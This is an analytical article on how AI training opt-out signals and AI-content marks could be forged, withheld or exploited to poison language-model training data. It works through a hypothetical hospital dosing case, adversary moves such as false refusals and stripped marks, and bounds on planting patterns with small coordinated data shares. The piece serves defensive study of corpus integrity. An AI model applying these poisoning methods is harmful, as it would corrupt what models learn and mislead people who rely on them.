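# Misuse of AI training opt-outs and provenance marks to steer what models learn

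## Opt-out signals, AI-content marks and the making of a training corpus

Developers of large language models train them mostly on text that automated programs, known as crawlers, copy from public websites. A website owner can publish an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement asking AI developers not to crawl the site or train on its content. AI-content marks are labels, metadata records and watermarks stating that an AI system made or edited a piece of content. Developers can use them to keep machine-written material out of their training data. When developers act on either kind of signal, anyone who can set, forge or withhold it gains some influence over what a model learns. An exclusion attack uses a signal to keep useful data out of the training corpus. An inclusion attack brings harmful data into the corpus, for example by leaving off a mark that would have kept it out. Both are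 forms of data poisoning, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by manipulating its training data.

In a hypothetical case, a university hospital runs a website with dosing advice for common drugs, and its pharmacists check every page. A line forbidding AI training then appears in a configuration file on the hospital's server. A second site has copied the hospital's pages, altered some of the doses, and set no restriction on training. A developer who follows both sites' settings excludes the hospital's pages and keeps the altered copy. The developer has broken no rule, but its corpus now contains only the wrong version of the dosing advice. The outcome is the same whether an intruder added the line, the hospital's lawyers requested it, or the company that hosts the site switched it on for all its customers. The last of these is an example of delegated consent, in which a platform or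 host opts out on the site owner's behalf.

### From web page to corpus

Curation is the series of steps between the hospital's server and a finished corpus, and it begins with a crawl. A compliant crawler requests the site's robots.txt file, checks which pages it may fetch, and then requests them one by one. Each reply contains the page itself and some header lines that human visitors don't see. Some developers run their own crawlers. Others start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes large crawls of the web, and so inherit crawling decisions made months or years earlier.

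Next, software extracts the readable text from each page, stripping out menus, scripts and formatting. Extraction also discards the HTTP headers and the hidden top part of the page, where several opt-out signals sit. A developer who wants to honour these signals has to read them beforehand and store the result alongside the text. Developers often don't keep such records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, described developers bundling data from many places without tracking where it came from or what its creators intended. They noted that in large collections assembled from hundreds of smaller datasets, the original provenance (the record of where content came from, who made it and how it was changed) often disappears.

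Filtering then removes spam, very short pages, pages in unwanted languages and text that a quality classifier scores poorly. This is also the natural stage to drop pages from sites on an opt-out list and to search the text for any signal that survived extraction.

Deduplication removes pages that are nearly the same. A common method cuts each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and measures how many runs two pages share:

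J = (runs found in both pages) / (runs found in either page)

Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take far too long, so developers use MinHash to compute short fingerprints, in which any single hash agrees between two pages with probability J. They sort the hashes into b bands of r hashes each and treat two pages as duplicates if at least one whole band agrees, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. Suppose the hospital's page has 500 words, and so 496 five-word runs. If the copyist changes ten well-spaced doses, up to 50 of those runs differ, and J could fall to 446/546, or about 0.82. With 14 bands of eight hashes, the method would still catch the pair about 95 per cent of the time. So when both sites reach this step, one of the two pages is usually removed, but the method doesn't favour the accurate one. If the hospital has opted out, its page isn't there to be matched,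 so the copy stays.

The last step is weighting, where the developer decides how often each source should appear during training. Opt-out signals don't act directly on this step, but each source removed earlier raises the share of the remaining sources. A developer who wants a fixed amount of medical text, for example, will draw more heavily on the medical sites still in the pool.

### What each signal looks like

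The signals differ in who can write them, where they are placed and how far along this path they persist. The canary string in the table is made up.

| Signal | One-line example | What it expresses | Step at which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | `Disallow: /` in a group headed `User-agent: GPTBot` | Do not fetch | Before the crawl |
| noai tag | `<meta name="robots" content="noai">` | No AI use of this page | After the fetch, before extraction |
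| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Rights reserved for text and data mining | At the crawl, or before extraction |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | Search allowed, training refused | Read at the crawl, applied in filtering |
| Content-Usage (draft) | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | Training refused | Read at the crawl, applied in filtering |
| Canary string | `CANARY-example-5d0e71` | Leave this document out of training | Filtering of extracted text |
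| AI-content mark | `digitalSourceType: trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | AI made this content | Filtering, if the mark survives |

The oldest of these is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that tells named crawlers which paths they may fetch. It dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in September 2022. The file consists of groups, each of which opens with the name of a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or with an asterisk, which covers every crawler that has no group of its own. The format does not mention AI, and Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), who compared ten mechanisms in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, classed robots.txt among those with no explicit AI preference. An owner who wants to refuse training has therefore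 had to learn the name of each AI company's crawler and block it. The paper also points out that a work's rights holder often has no say over the robots.txt file of the site that displays it.

The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced the noai tag in 2022. It adds a word for AI to the robots meta tag, a line in a page's HTML head that search engines already read. A related tag, noimageai, covers images. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium developed TDMRep (Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol). An owner can place it in a file on the server, in a page's HTTP headers, in the page itself or in a file's metadata, and can attach a policy with licence terms. Hutiri and colleagues show that these placement options make TDMRep one of the few mechanisms that can cover a whole site, a single page or a single work.

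Content Signals is a robots.txt extension from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. It lets websites state separate preferences for search, AI training, and feeding a page to a model as it answers. Cloudflare can add these preferences to its customers' robots.txt files for them, which makes the extension a working example of delegated consent.

A canary string is a unique code that authors place in a document so that developers can find it and exclude the document from training. Researchers who build tests for AI models use canary strings to keep the questions and answers out of training data. The string is part of the text, so it survives extraction and stays in any copy unless someone deletes it. It works only if the developer searches for it, and it does not show who put it there.

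AI-content marks differ from opt-out signals in that they describe the content's origin and leave the developer to decide what to do with it. One reason to act on them is to avoid training a model on other models' output, and Longpre and colleagues list better provenance records as a way to avoid including synthetic data by accident. A mark can be a label as simple as a caption, a metadata record inside the file, or a watermark hidden in the content itself. The industry's Content Credentials format adds a cryptographic signature to the metadata. To watermark text, a generator can use a secret key to split its vocabulary in two before each word and favour one half. In 200 words of ordinary prose, about 100 would fall in the favoured halves by chance. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so a detector with the key can flag it. Labels and metadata are easily lost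 in extraction, while a text watermark survives it, but outsiders can forge some marks and strip others.

### Refusing a crawl and refusing a use

Site owners can use a `Disallow` line in an ordinary robots.txt group to ask a crawler not to fetch certain pages. A training preference lets the crawler fetch a page but restricts what the developer does with it afterwards. Site owners often want only the training restriction, because they depend on search engines to send them readers.

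An IETF working group called AI Preferences has been drafting a standard way to express preferences about AI use. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a Content-Usage rule for robots.txt and a matching header that a server can send with each page. Their example file lets one named crawler, ExampleBot, fetch the whole site and allows training on all of it. Every other crawler may fetch anything except pages under `/never/`, and the file refuses training on the pages they may fetch, except those under `/ai-ok/`. Pages under `/never/` carry no training preference for these crawlers, because under the draft preferences attach only to pages that a crawler may fetch. If the same text reaches a developer another way, such as through a mirror site or a purchased dataset, the `Disallow` line on the original gives no indication of whether training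 is allowed.

Crawlers follow the robots.txt file that is current when they fetch a page, though they may use a stored copy for up to 24 hours. Changes to the file are not retroactive, so under this draft an owner who opts out today has no claim over pages crawled last year, and an owner who deletes a false opt-out has to wait for the crawler to return.

A companion draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines what the preferences mean. It defines AI training as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", which excludes models that only classify, rank or score. A developer who reads a page's signals gets one of three answers for each category of use: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The draft sets no default for unknown. If statements attached to the content conflict and the developer has no other way to settle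 the conflict, the use is disallowed if any of them disallows it. For crawling, by contrast, RFC 9309 prefers the permissive rule when two rules of equal length conflict. Small mistakes tend to make the answer unknown. For example, the labels are case-sensitive, so an owner who types `Train-AI=n` has expressed no preference.

Keller and Thomson write that the recipient of a preference can assume nothing about where it came from unless the signal explicitly identifies its source. A line in robots.txt, for example, shows only that the server sent it. They add that "preferences are not a security mechanism". Their text is still under negotiation, and according to its opening note, none of it reflects the working group's consensus.

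### The shared token of October 2026

While that work continued, four companies agreed on something simpler. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an Internet-Draft of 30 October 2026, proposed that a site should write an ordinary robots.txt group with a purpose in the place where a crawler's name would go. Kevin Kelley works at Anthropic. His example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, runs to three lines:

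```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Under this heading, `Disallow` means "do not train on these pages" and `Allow` means "you may". The example disallows training on the whole site except the press kit, and as in any robots.txt group, the longest matching path takes precedence. A training crawler that respects these lines will still request the page, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, so an owner who wants to prevent the visit must still block the crawler by name or at the network's edge.

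The design has a precedent in Google-Extended, a robots.txt name that belongs to no separate crawler. Google presents it, in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, as a control over how website content trains its models. Reusing the old format is practical because existing software can already read it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the working group's Content-Usage rule does a similar job, but many crawlers now in service could read the token sooner. According to Sasson, Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it does not recognise.

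Sasson reports that under the draft, a wildcard group (one headed by an asterisk) never applies to the `__usage_ai-training` token, so a file without a group for that token contains no training preference. The likely reason is that owners wrote millions of wildcard groups for crawlers, to manage server load or hide login pages from search engines. Treating those groups as views on AI training would assign owners preferences they hadn't expressed. By contrast, an owner can place the working group's Content-Usage rule in a wildcard group, where it applies to every crawler without a group of its own.

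The four companies promised different things, on different dates. As of early December 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet started honouring the token.

Google made its commitment in a post by John Mueller, which Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. If a site opts out through the token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. Google-Extended governs both training and grounding, the practice of giving a model web pages to draw on while it answers. A site that refuses training through the token will therefore also drop out of the web sources behind Gemini's answers, unless it explicitly allows Google-Extended. Mueller gives 2027 as the target, and a note that Rijo found in Google's crawler documentation narrows this to early 2027.

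Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 as it crawls, and will keep grounding as a separate choice. On 1 March 2027 it will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. Sasson warns that during the changeover, once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags across the whole site, so an owner who converts a few pages first loses the old tags' protection on the rest.

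OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will implement the signal "in the coming months" and keep respecting its existing crawler controls. It has not explained which rule prevails if a site's GPTBot group and its shared group conflict.

Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", but he gave no completion date. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Anthropic already honours the token. Kelley's statement, which Rijo quotes, is the better guide, and it describes work in progress.

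None of this makes the token a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's page for this one carries a notice that it has no endorsement or formal standing. Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, found its status unchanged on 28 November. Cooper expects this may matter little, because the token could become the usual way to refuse training if the largest search and AI companies adopt it, whatever the working group decides. Adoption would also extend the reach of a single false line. Until now, anyone who wanted to hide the hospital's site from four developers had to know and list the names each one uses, but with the token a two-line group would be enough.

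### The legal duty to obey

A developer that suspected the hospital's notice was false might ignore it, but in the European Union that carries legal risk. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), this permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting those reservations. The Act set the duty to begin in August 2025 and the European Commission's powers to enforce it to begin in August 2026. Its recitals extend the duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

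The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into specific commitments, including that signatories' crawlers will read and follow robots.txt. The Code is voluntary, and Cooper described it in November 2026 as a compliance mechanism that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed. Mueller's post presents the shared token as consistent with the Code, which suggests that Google expects regulators to accept it as a valid way to reserve rights, though no EU ruling has yet settled that. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt out* reports that by June 2026 the UK's competition regulator had imposed a binding requirement on Google over a related issue, opt-outs from AI features in search.

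Article 4(3) protects a reservation made by the rightholder, but a robots.txt line shows only that somebody controlled the server or an account with the company that runs it. A false notice on the hospital's site would not be a real reservation, but a developer could not tell that from the file. Most legal departments will choose to obey such a notice, because obeying a false one loses some good pages, while ignoring a real one could infringe copyright across an entire site.

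Keller and Thomson note that a contract or other specific arrangement can override a machine-readable preference, so the developer could ask the hospital for a licence. That is feasible for a few hundred valuable sites but not for millions. A site's failure to opt out does not oblige anyone to train on it, so the developer is free to discard the copycat site's altered doses if it can tell that they are wrong.

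## What an adversary could do with these signals: analysis of the rules

The adversary in the hospital example can't edit the developer's corpus, filters or model. It can influence only the web pages that crawlers collect and the signals that come with them. Assuming the developer obeys those signals, an adversary can try to make a model learn less from good text or more from bad text, which is text the developer would throw out if it knew what was in it, such as the copy with the altered doses.

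### Who can write a signal

At least six parties can set a signal for a page, and the author of the text is often not among them.

| Party | Hold over the signal | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Edits the file, headers and pages | Keeps text from competitors, or leaves planted text open |
| Hosting platform | Sets one policy for all its users | Bargaining power over licences, or an edge for its own models |
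| Network intermediary | Adds lines or headers on the way to the crawler | A service to sell; reach over every customer if someone misuses it |
| Intruder | Changes a server file or an account setting | Removes a trusted source without altering any visible page |
| Buyer of an expired domain | Takes over an address that old links and datasets still use | A respectable address for planted text |
| Person who reposts text | Sets the rules at the new location | Opens refused text to training, alters it, or labels it falsely |

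At a September 2024 Internet Architecture Board workshop on AI opt-outs, participants pointed out that the site administrator usually controls robots.txt, and that the administrator of a platform with many authors may give them no way to state a preference (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*).

A false opt-out is attractive to an intruder because it is hard to notice. If someone vandalised the hospital's dosing tables, a pharmacist would probably notice within days, but a new line in robots.txt doesn't change the pages that staff and patients read. A server can also send crawlers a different robots.txt from the one it sends browsers, which is a form of cloaking, so an owner who checks the file may find nothing wrong.

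Other parties have ordinary commercial reasons to block crawlers. Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, notes that some platform owners also develop AI models. Such a company can refuse rival crawlers while training on the same posts itself. Its rivals' corpora then lose good text, even though the company is not trying to distort what their models learn.

Some false refusals arise without an adversary. *Prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (Kahle, 2025) describes a deputy librarian of Congress who tried repeatedly, and failed, to remove a crawler exclusion from public-domain material on the Library's website, even though the exclusion was not Library policy. Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, adds that technicians often write such rules for a temporary problem and never delete them. An adversary can exploit these leftover rules without forging anything.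 Because robots.txt files are public, anyone can look up which subjects have lost their best sources and publish on those subjects.

### Four moves

In a false refusal, someone attaches an opt-out signal, like the line in the hospital's file, to good text against the owner's wishes. This requires some control over the server, the pages or the account used to manage them.

An adversary can permit training on its pages without forging anything. The copyist's permission to train on the altered doses, for example, is genuine. A stricter default would not help either. Hardie argues that developers should treat silence as refusal, because consent has to be explicit. That is a reasonable position on authors' rights, but as a filter it would favor an adversary, who will readily grant permission, over the many careful sites that have never stated a preference. Suppose a pool holds 900 good pages and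 100 bad ones, and explicit permission appears on every bad page but only one in twenty good pages. The developer would keep 45 good pages and 100 bad ones.

An adversary can put a false AI mark on human text to get it excluded by developers who drop machine-made material. Someone who reposts the hospital's advice can't label the original, but can label the copy. A developer might extend a mark from one copy to all its near-duplicates, which is otherwise a sensible way to catch AI text that has lost its label. One mislabelled copy on a throwaway site could then cause the developer to drop the hospital's own page from the training data.

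Finally, an adversary can leave the mark off AI text. They can generate thousands of pages of bad dosing advice and publish them as if a person had written them. A missing mark proves little, because honest sites lose marks too. The workshop participants observed that site operators commonly strip metadata to shrink files and protect privacy.

An adversary needs access to somebody else's text, or at least a copy of it, to create a false refusal or a false mark, but needs only a website to publish text that is open to training or lacks a mark.

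### The effect on the corpus

All four moves act on two quantities: the fraction of good text that the developer removes, r_good, and the fraction of bad text that it removes, r_bad. If bad text makes up a share q of the pool to begin with, the developer keeps q(1 − r_bad) of bad text and (1 − q)(1 − r_good) of good text. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of bad to good text in the corpus:

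odds after = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − r_bad) / (1 − r_good)]

Suppose that 10 out of 100 pages are bad, so q is 10 per cent, and that 60 per cent of the good pages and 10 per cent of the bad ones carry training opt-outs. These are round figures, but surveys have measured a similar gap among news sites. The opt-outs remove 54 good pages and one bad page. Nine of the remaining 45 pages are bad, so the bad share has doubled to 20 per cent. In the formula, the odds that a page is bad start at 1 to 9, are multiplied by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and end at 1 to 4.

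The amount of bad text in this example has fallen slightly. It rises only if the developer makes up the lost volume. If the developer repeats the 45 remaining pages until they fill the original 100 places, the model trains on bad text 20 times, compared with 10 times without refusals.

The formula also shows that an adversary can gain more by making good pages refuse than by opening bad ones. Opening the one bad page that still refuses raises the bad share from 20 to about 22 per cent, and then there are no bad pages left to open. Raising the refusal rate on good pages from 60 to 70 per cent instead raises the bad share from 20 to 25 per cent, and each further increase of the same size has a larger effect. With AI marks, the adversary can gain more by changing the bad text. If a developer's filter removes 80 per cent of bad AI text because of its marks, leaving all the marks off multiplies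 the surviving bad text by five.

Copies weaken the effect of a refusal. A robots.txt line applies to a location, and Nottingham and Krishnan report that when someone copies text to a new site, the old preference doesn't carry over unless someone transfers it. Hardie raised the same point as a problem for authors, who can't tell whether a developer ignored their opt-out or found the text elsewhere, but it also protects the corpus. If half of the 54 refused good pages in the example also exist, unaltered, on sites that allow training, the developer recovers 27 of them. The corpus then has 63 good pages and nine bad ones, so 12.5 per cent are bad. The protection is smaller if the copies are on the same few platforms, because one policy change can then remove many of them at once.

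Authors would prefer an opt-out that applies wherever their text is copied, and a registry could provide one. Illyes and Thomson describe this as a database that links a preference to an identifier for the content and to a means of identifying whoever declared it. The identifier could be a fingerprint that still matches after small edits. But a false entry would also apply to every copy at once, so the registry's safety would depend almost entirely on verifying who declares each preference.

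The effect is stronger for rare topics. An unusual drug might have only 20 pages on the whole web, 18 good and two bad, with 16 of the good ones on two reference sites. If both sites refuse, the developer is left with two good pages and two bad ones. Similar damage can happen by chance. When a topic depends on three independent good sites, each with a 60 per cent chance of refusing, all three refuse about 22 per cent of the time. With 30 such sites, the probability is below one in four million. A large supply of text on other subjects does not replace the missing pages on a rare drug. At the workshop, one AI vendor seemed unworried by opt-outs because "there are plenty of tokens available", which may be right about the total volume of text.

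### Openings in the preference drafts

The IETF drafts give a recipient no way to detect a false refusal. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary allows for a future method of attaching preferences that would identify their source, possibly with authentication, but neither the robots.txt rule nor the HTTP header in the companion draft identifies the source. The omission reflects a choice made at the 2024 workshop, where participants broadly agreed to leave authentication of content owners, enforcement, registries and audits out of scope, at least at first.

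*A Verifiable-Credential Binding for AI Usage Preferences* (Wallace, 2026), an individual proposal, describes a signed grant that lets a rights holder lift a refusal for one named developer. The grant states the category of use and how long the permission lasts, contains a cryptographic digest of the exact text, and can include a reference that lets the grantor revoke it later. A hospital that discovered a false opt-out could issue a grant while it repaired its server. But the mechanism does not establish whether the grantor had the authority to give permission. In Wallace's example, a verifier looks up the signing key at the grantor's web domain, so a valid signature mainly proves control of that domain. An intruder on the server or the buyer of an expired domain may also have that control.

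Without authentication, the rule for combining conflicting statements matters more. By default, the vocabulary lets any refusal override any permission. This default remains in version 08 of 14 September 2026, and the IETF (2026) mailing-list index shows no later version up to 6 November. The rule often serves authors well, since a photographer's refusal can survive a platform's blanket permission. But a single false refusal also overrides any number of true permissions. If the hospital sent `train-ai=y` with every page, one `train-ai=n` rule from its host would still exclude them all.

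A different rule applies when a single statement repeats a label. Keller and Thomson warn that only the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` permits training. Anyone who can add to the end of a statement can therefore reverse it in either direction.

Ties between crawling rules instead resolve to permission, even when the rules are in different groups. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), published as RFC 9309, requires a crawler to merge all the groups that name it. If a host adds a group containing `Disallow: /` to a file where the owner has already written `Allow: /` for the same crawler, the crawler may still fetch the site. If the host and the owner disagree in Content-Usage rules for the same path, the refusal stands. The shared training token of October 2026 borrows the crawling syntax, so its ties should also resolve to permission, though the companies have yet to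 show how their systems will behave. In practice, the tie-break protects few owners, because access is the default and most have no reason to write an Allow rule. Even if an owner has written one, a Disallow rule with a longer path would override it.

Under RFC 9309, an adversary can also cause a refusal without editing robots.txt. If server or network errors make the file unreachable, a crawler must assume that the whole site is disallowed, so an outage during a crawl has the same effect as a false disallow line. Only after a reasonably long time, for which the specification suggests 30 days, may the crawler treat the file as unavailable or keep using a stored copy. Crawlers should also follow at least five redirects for robots.txt, even to other hosts, and apply the rules they find there to the original site. An owner who redirects the file to a contractor's domain therefore lets the contractor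 set the policy, and if that domain lapses, whoever buys it next can set the policy instead.

A brief intrusion can have effects that outlast it. Crawlers may reuse a stored robots.txt file for up to 24 hours, so a false line that stands for ten minutes could govern a day of crawling if a crawler reads the file during those minutes. Preferences attach when a page is fetched, so anyone who trains on that crawl still goes without the hospital's pages after the hospital deletes the line. Similarly, a bad page that a crawler took while it was open stays in that crawl after its host closes it. How long a reading should count is still unsettled. The question of which party a robots.txt reading binds, and for how long, came up in a thread on the working group's list on 6 November.

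The drafts' security sections deal with a different attacker, one whose input might crash a crawler. Illyes and Thomson acknowledge that preference text can come from "potential adversaries", but they focus on parsing it safely and note that a robots.txt file can run to 500 kibibytes. Koster advises developers to limit memory use, reject invalid characters and treat the file's contents as untrusted. He also warns owners that listing a path makes it public. Keller and Thomson refer readers to the parsing advice for the underlying format. This guidance is useful against that attacker, but a correctly formatted false refusal passes all of these checks.

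Search engines once faced a similar problem. Hardie recalls that early engines relied on metadata to classify pages, and that publishers filled the tags with unrelated terms. Search companies moved to crawling the full text and building their own indexes. They could do that because anyone can compare a tag about a page's subject with the page itself. Developers can check an AI mark this way to some extent, since machine-made text may leave traces. But a refusal records what somebody wants, and reading the hospital's dosing tables won't reveal whether the hospital wants developers to use them.

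### What a coordinated minority can teach a model

The odds formula gives the share of bad text in a corpus, but not how much of it a model will learn. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) answers this for a simpler setting. A firm trains a classifier on data from many people, and a fraction α of them, the collective, agree to change their own data in a coordinated way. The researchers had in mind gig workers, who might edit their CVs to influence a platform's ranking, and they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics applies equally to a hostile group.

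To plant a pattern, members add a rare signal to their data, such as an unusual character, and attach a chosen label. Success, S, is the probability that the trained classifier gives that label to an ordinary input once someone adds the signal to it. For a classifier that fits the data perfectly, the guarantee is:

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here ξ is a ceiling on how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how far the chosen label trails the most likely one when the signal does occur there. Among examples that carry the signal, the collective supplies an amount α and everyone else supplies at most ξ(1 − α), and a good classifier learns the dominant label. If one ordinary example in 10,000 carries the signal and Δ is 1, a collective of about 0.1 per cent is enough to guarantee 90 per cent success. This version of the formula leaves out the term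 for imperfect classifiers, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in their August 2024 revision.

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the ratio of ordinary data to the collective's data, the inverse of the odds in the corpus formula. An exclusion attack therefore strengthens a planting attack. If refusals multiply the odds in the collective's favour by 2.25, the maximum shortfall from complete success shrinks by the same factor, so guaranteed success of 90 per cent rises to about 95.6 per cent. This assumes that refusals remove the same share of ordinary data with the signal as without it. If they mainly remove pages that carry the signal, as when the signal is a drug's name and the refusing sites are the main references on that drug, ξ also falls and an even smaller collective is enough.

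Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model that predicts IT skills. Members of the collective inserted a rare dash every 20 words. If they could also change the skill labels, they reliably controlled the output with under 0.5 per cent of the training data, fewer than 125 CVs. With changes to the text alone, they needed about 10 per cent of the CVs in the target class, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. This put the target skill in the model's list of predictions but did not consistently make it the top prediction.

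Erasing a pattern means making the classifier ignore some feature, such as the length of a video. In this theory, members do not withhold their examples but relabel them with whatever label would be most likely if the feature were hidden. Erasure can take a much larger group. If hiding the feature shifts the label probabilities by one percentage point on average, by the paper's measure, the group needs about 17 per cent of the data for the bound to guarantee 90 per cent success. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds a third aim, "unplanting", in which a group tries to prevent an association between a signal and a label. This is closer to the aim of an exclusion attack on the hospital, though members again alter their data rather than withdraw it.

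Several of the theory's assumptions fail for large language models in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict web text. Two of these failures favour the attacker. The theory treats each person as one data point, but one operator can publish a million pages and needs no collective. It also treats the text and its label as separate, but in pretraining the next word is the label, so whoever writes a page controls both.

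Some differences between the theory and pretraining favour the developer. The firm in the theory trains on whatever it receives, while a curator removes near-duplicates and low-quality pages and would probably target a pattern repeated across thousands of pages. The guarantees also need a classifier close to the best possible fit. In the CV experiments, success fell when the model trained for fewer passes over the data, and a pretraining run may see many documents only once or a few times. Competing groups are a further complication. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), success depends on how a planted signal conflicts with data already in the pool, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) finds trade-offs between the sizes of groups and the similarity of their aims. The latter framework still concerns classifiers and was tested on synthetic and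 US Census data. The theory gives good reason to think that a small share of coordinated text can be enough when a pattern is rare, but its percentages don't carry over to pretraining.

### How many good pages an adversary can reach

A serious objection to the exclusion half of this threat model is that an adversary controls very few good pages. Breaking into enough sites to exclude one good page in a thousand would involve many crimes, yet it would raise the bad share in the 100-page example only from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. Publishing more bad text would be easier and safer.

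The main reply is that platforms and intermediaries can exclude many pages at once. Much of the web's content now sits on large platforms, as Hardie notes, and Kahle complains that robots.txt gives them "inappropriate power" over what their users publish. A company that hosts a fifth of the good pages could exclude them all with one policy change. If bad pages started at 10 per cent of the total and were all hosted elsewhere, their share would rise to about 12 per cent. An outsider who took over one administrator's account might be able to do the same.

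A platform-wide refusal also covers the platform's bad pages, which weakens the reply. If it removes good and bad pages at the same rate, the odds don't change. They do change if the platform hosts mostly good text, or if its customers react differently to the default. An adversary who wants to be in training data will find the setting and switch it off, while a hospital where no one is responsible for the setting will probably leave it on. A large shift across the whole corpus is therefore more likely to come from defaults and neglect than from break-ins. The objection is much weaker for the unusual drug with two reference sites, since an intruder would need access to only two accounts.

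## Surveys and field tests: who opts out and which crawlers comply

Few websites refused AI crawlers before the middle of 2023, partly because there were hardly any crawler names for owners to list in robots.txt. OpenAI announced GPTBot on 7 August 2023, and Google added Google-Extended on 28 September (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). Refusals then spread fastest among the sites that AI developers had relied on most.

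Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how robots.txt restrictions changed across 14,000 web domains behind the public training corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used Internet Archive copies of each site's robots.txt going back to January 2016, and weighted each site by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models train on) it contributed. They counted a site as restricted if it completely shut out at least one of the AI companies or web archives they tracked. In mid-2023 restricted sites supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens. By April 2024 they supplied 5 to 7 per cent of the full corpora, and 20 to 33 per cent of the tokens from the roughly 4,000 largest sources. Among news sites in that top group, the restricted share rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.

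How much data a developer lost depended heavily on how well known it was. Among the 2,000 largest sources in C4, sites that refused OpenAI held 25.9 per cent of the tokens, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta. These figures are a little rough. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the audit's software misread about one robots.txt file in ten, an error Longpre's team has since corrected.

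The rise then slowed. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14 per cent of the largest sites and 8 to 10 per cent of the others refused at least one AI crawler outright, and the share among the largest had begun to dip. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many after their publishers signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

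Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot. Most belonged to publishers with deals or to businesses that may have wanted traffic, but Liu and colleagues also found popular right-wing misinformation sites among them, and suggest that these sites' owners may want to spread misinformation to language models. By 2026, according to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt* (2026), site owners both refused and explicitly allowed GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler. Explicit permission usually changes little for a crawler, but it shows that some owners want their sites in the training data.

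### Reputable news and misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found opt-out rates among news sites close to those in the earlier 100-page example, where 60 per cent of good pages and 10 per cent of bad ones opted out. The paper takes its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers rate media outlets by hand. Its misinformation group consists of 710 sites that the reviewers call questionable or place under conspiracy and pseudoscience, and that have low or very low marks for factual reporting. The 3,369 reputable sites have high or very high marks and at most a mild political lean. Outlets with middling marks are in neither group, which probably makes the contrast sharper than it would be across all news sites.

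The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt from seven locations around the world and searched it for 63 AI crawler names. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 per cent of reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, compared with fewer than one for misinformation sites. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file. If all sites without a valid file are counted as allowing AI crawlers, the shares fall to about 58 and 7 per cent.

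No developer runs all 63 crawlers, so the rates for single names are a better guide to what one company loses. These are the rates for May 2025, from copies in the Internet Archive:

| Name in robots.txt | Reputable sites refusing | Misinformation sites refusing | Effect on the odds of misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 4.8% | × 2.0 |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 48.3% | 3.1% | × 1.9 |
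| Google-Extended (Google) | 43.7% | 3.1% | × 1.7 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 42.2% | 3.0% | × 1.7 |

The last column shows the result of applying the odds formula to each pair of rates, as if every site held the same amount of text and nobody had copied it elsewhere.

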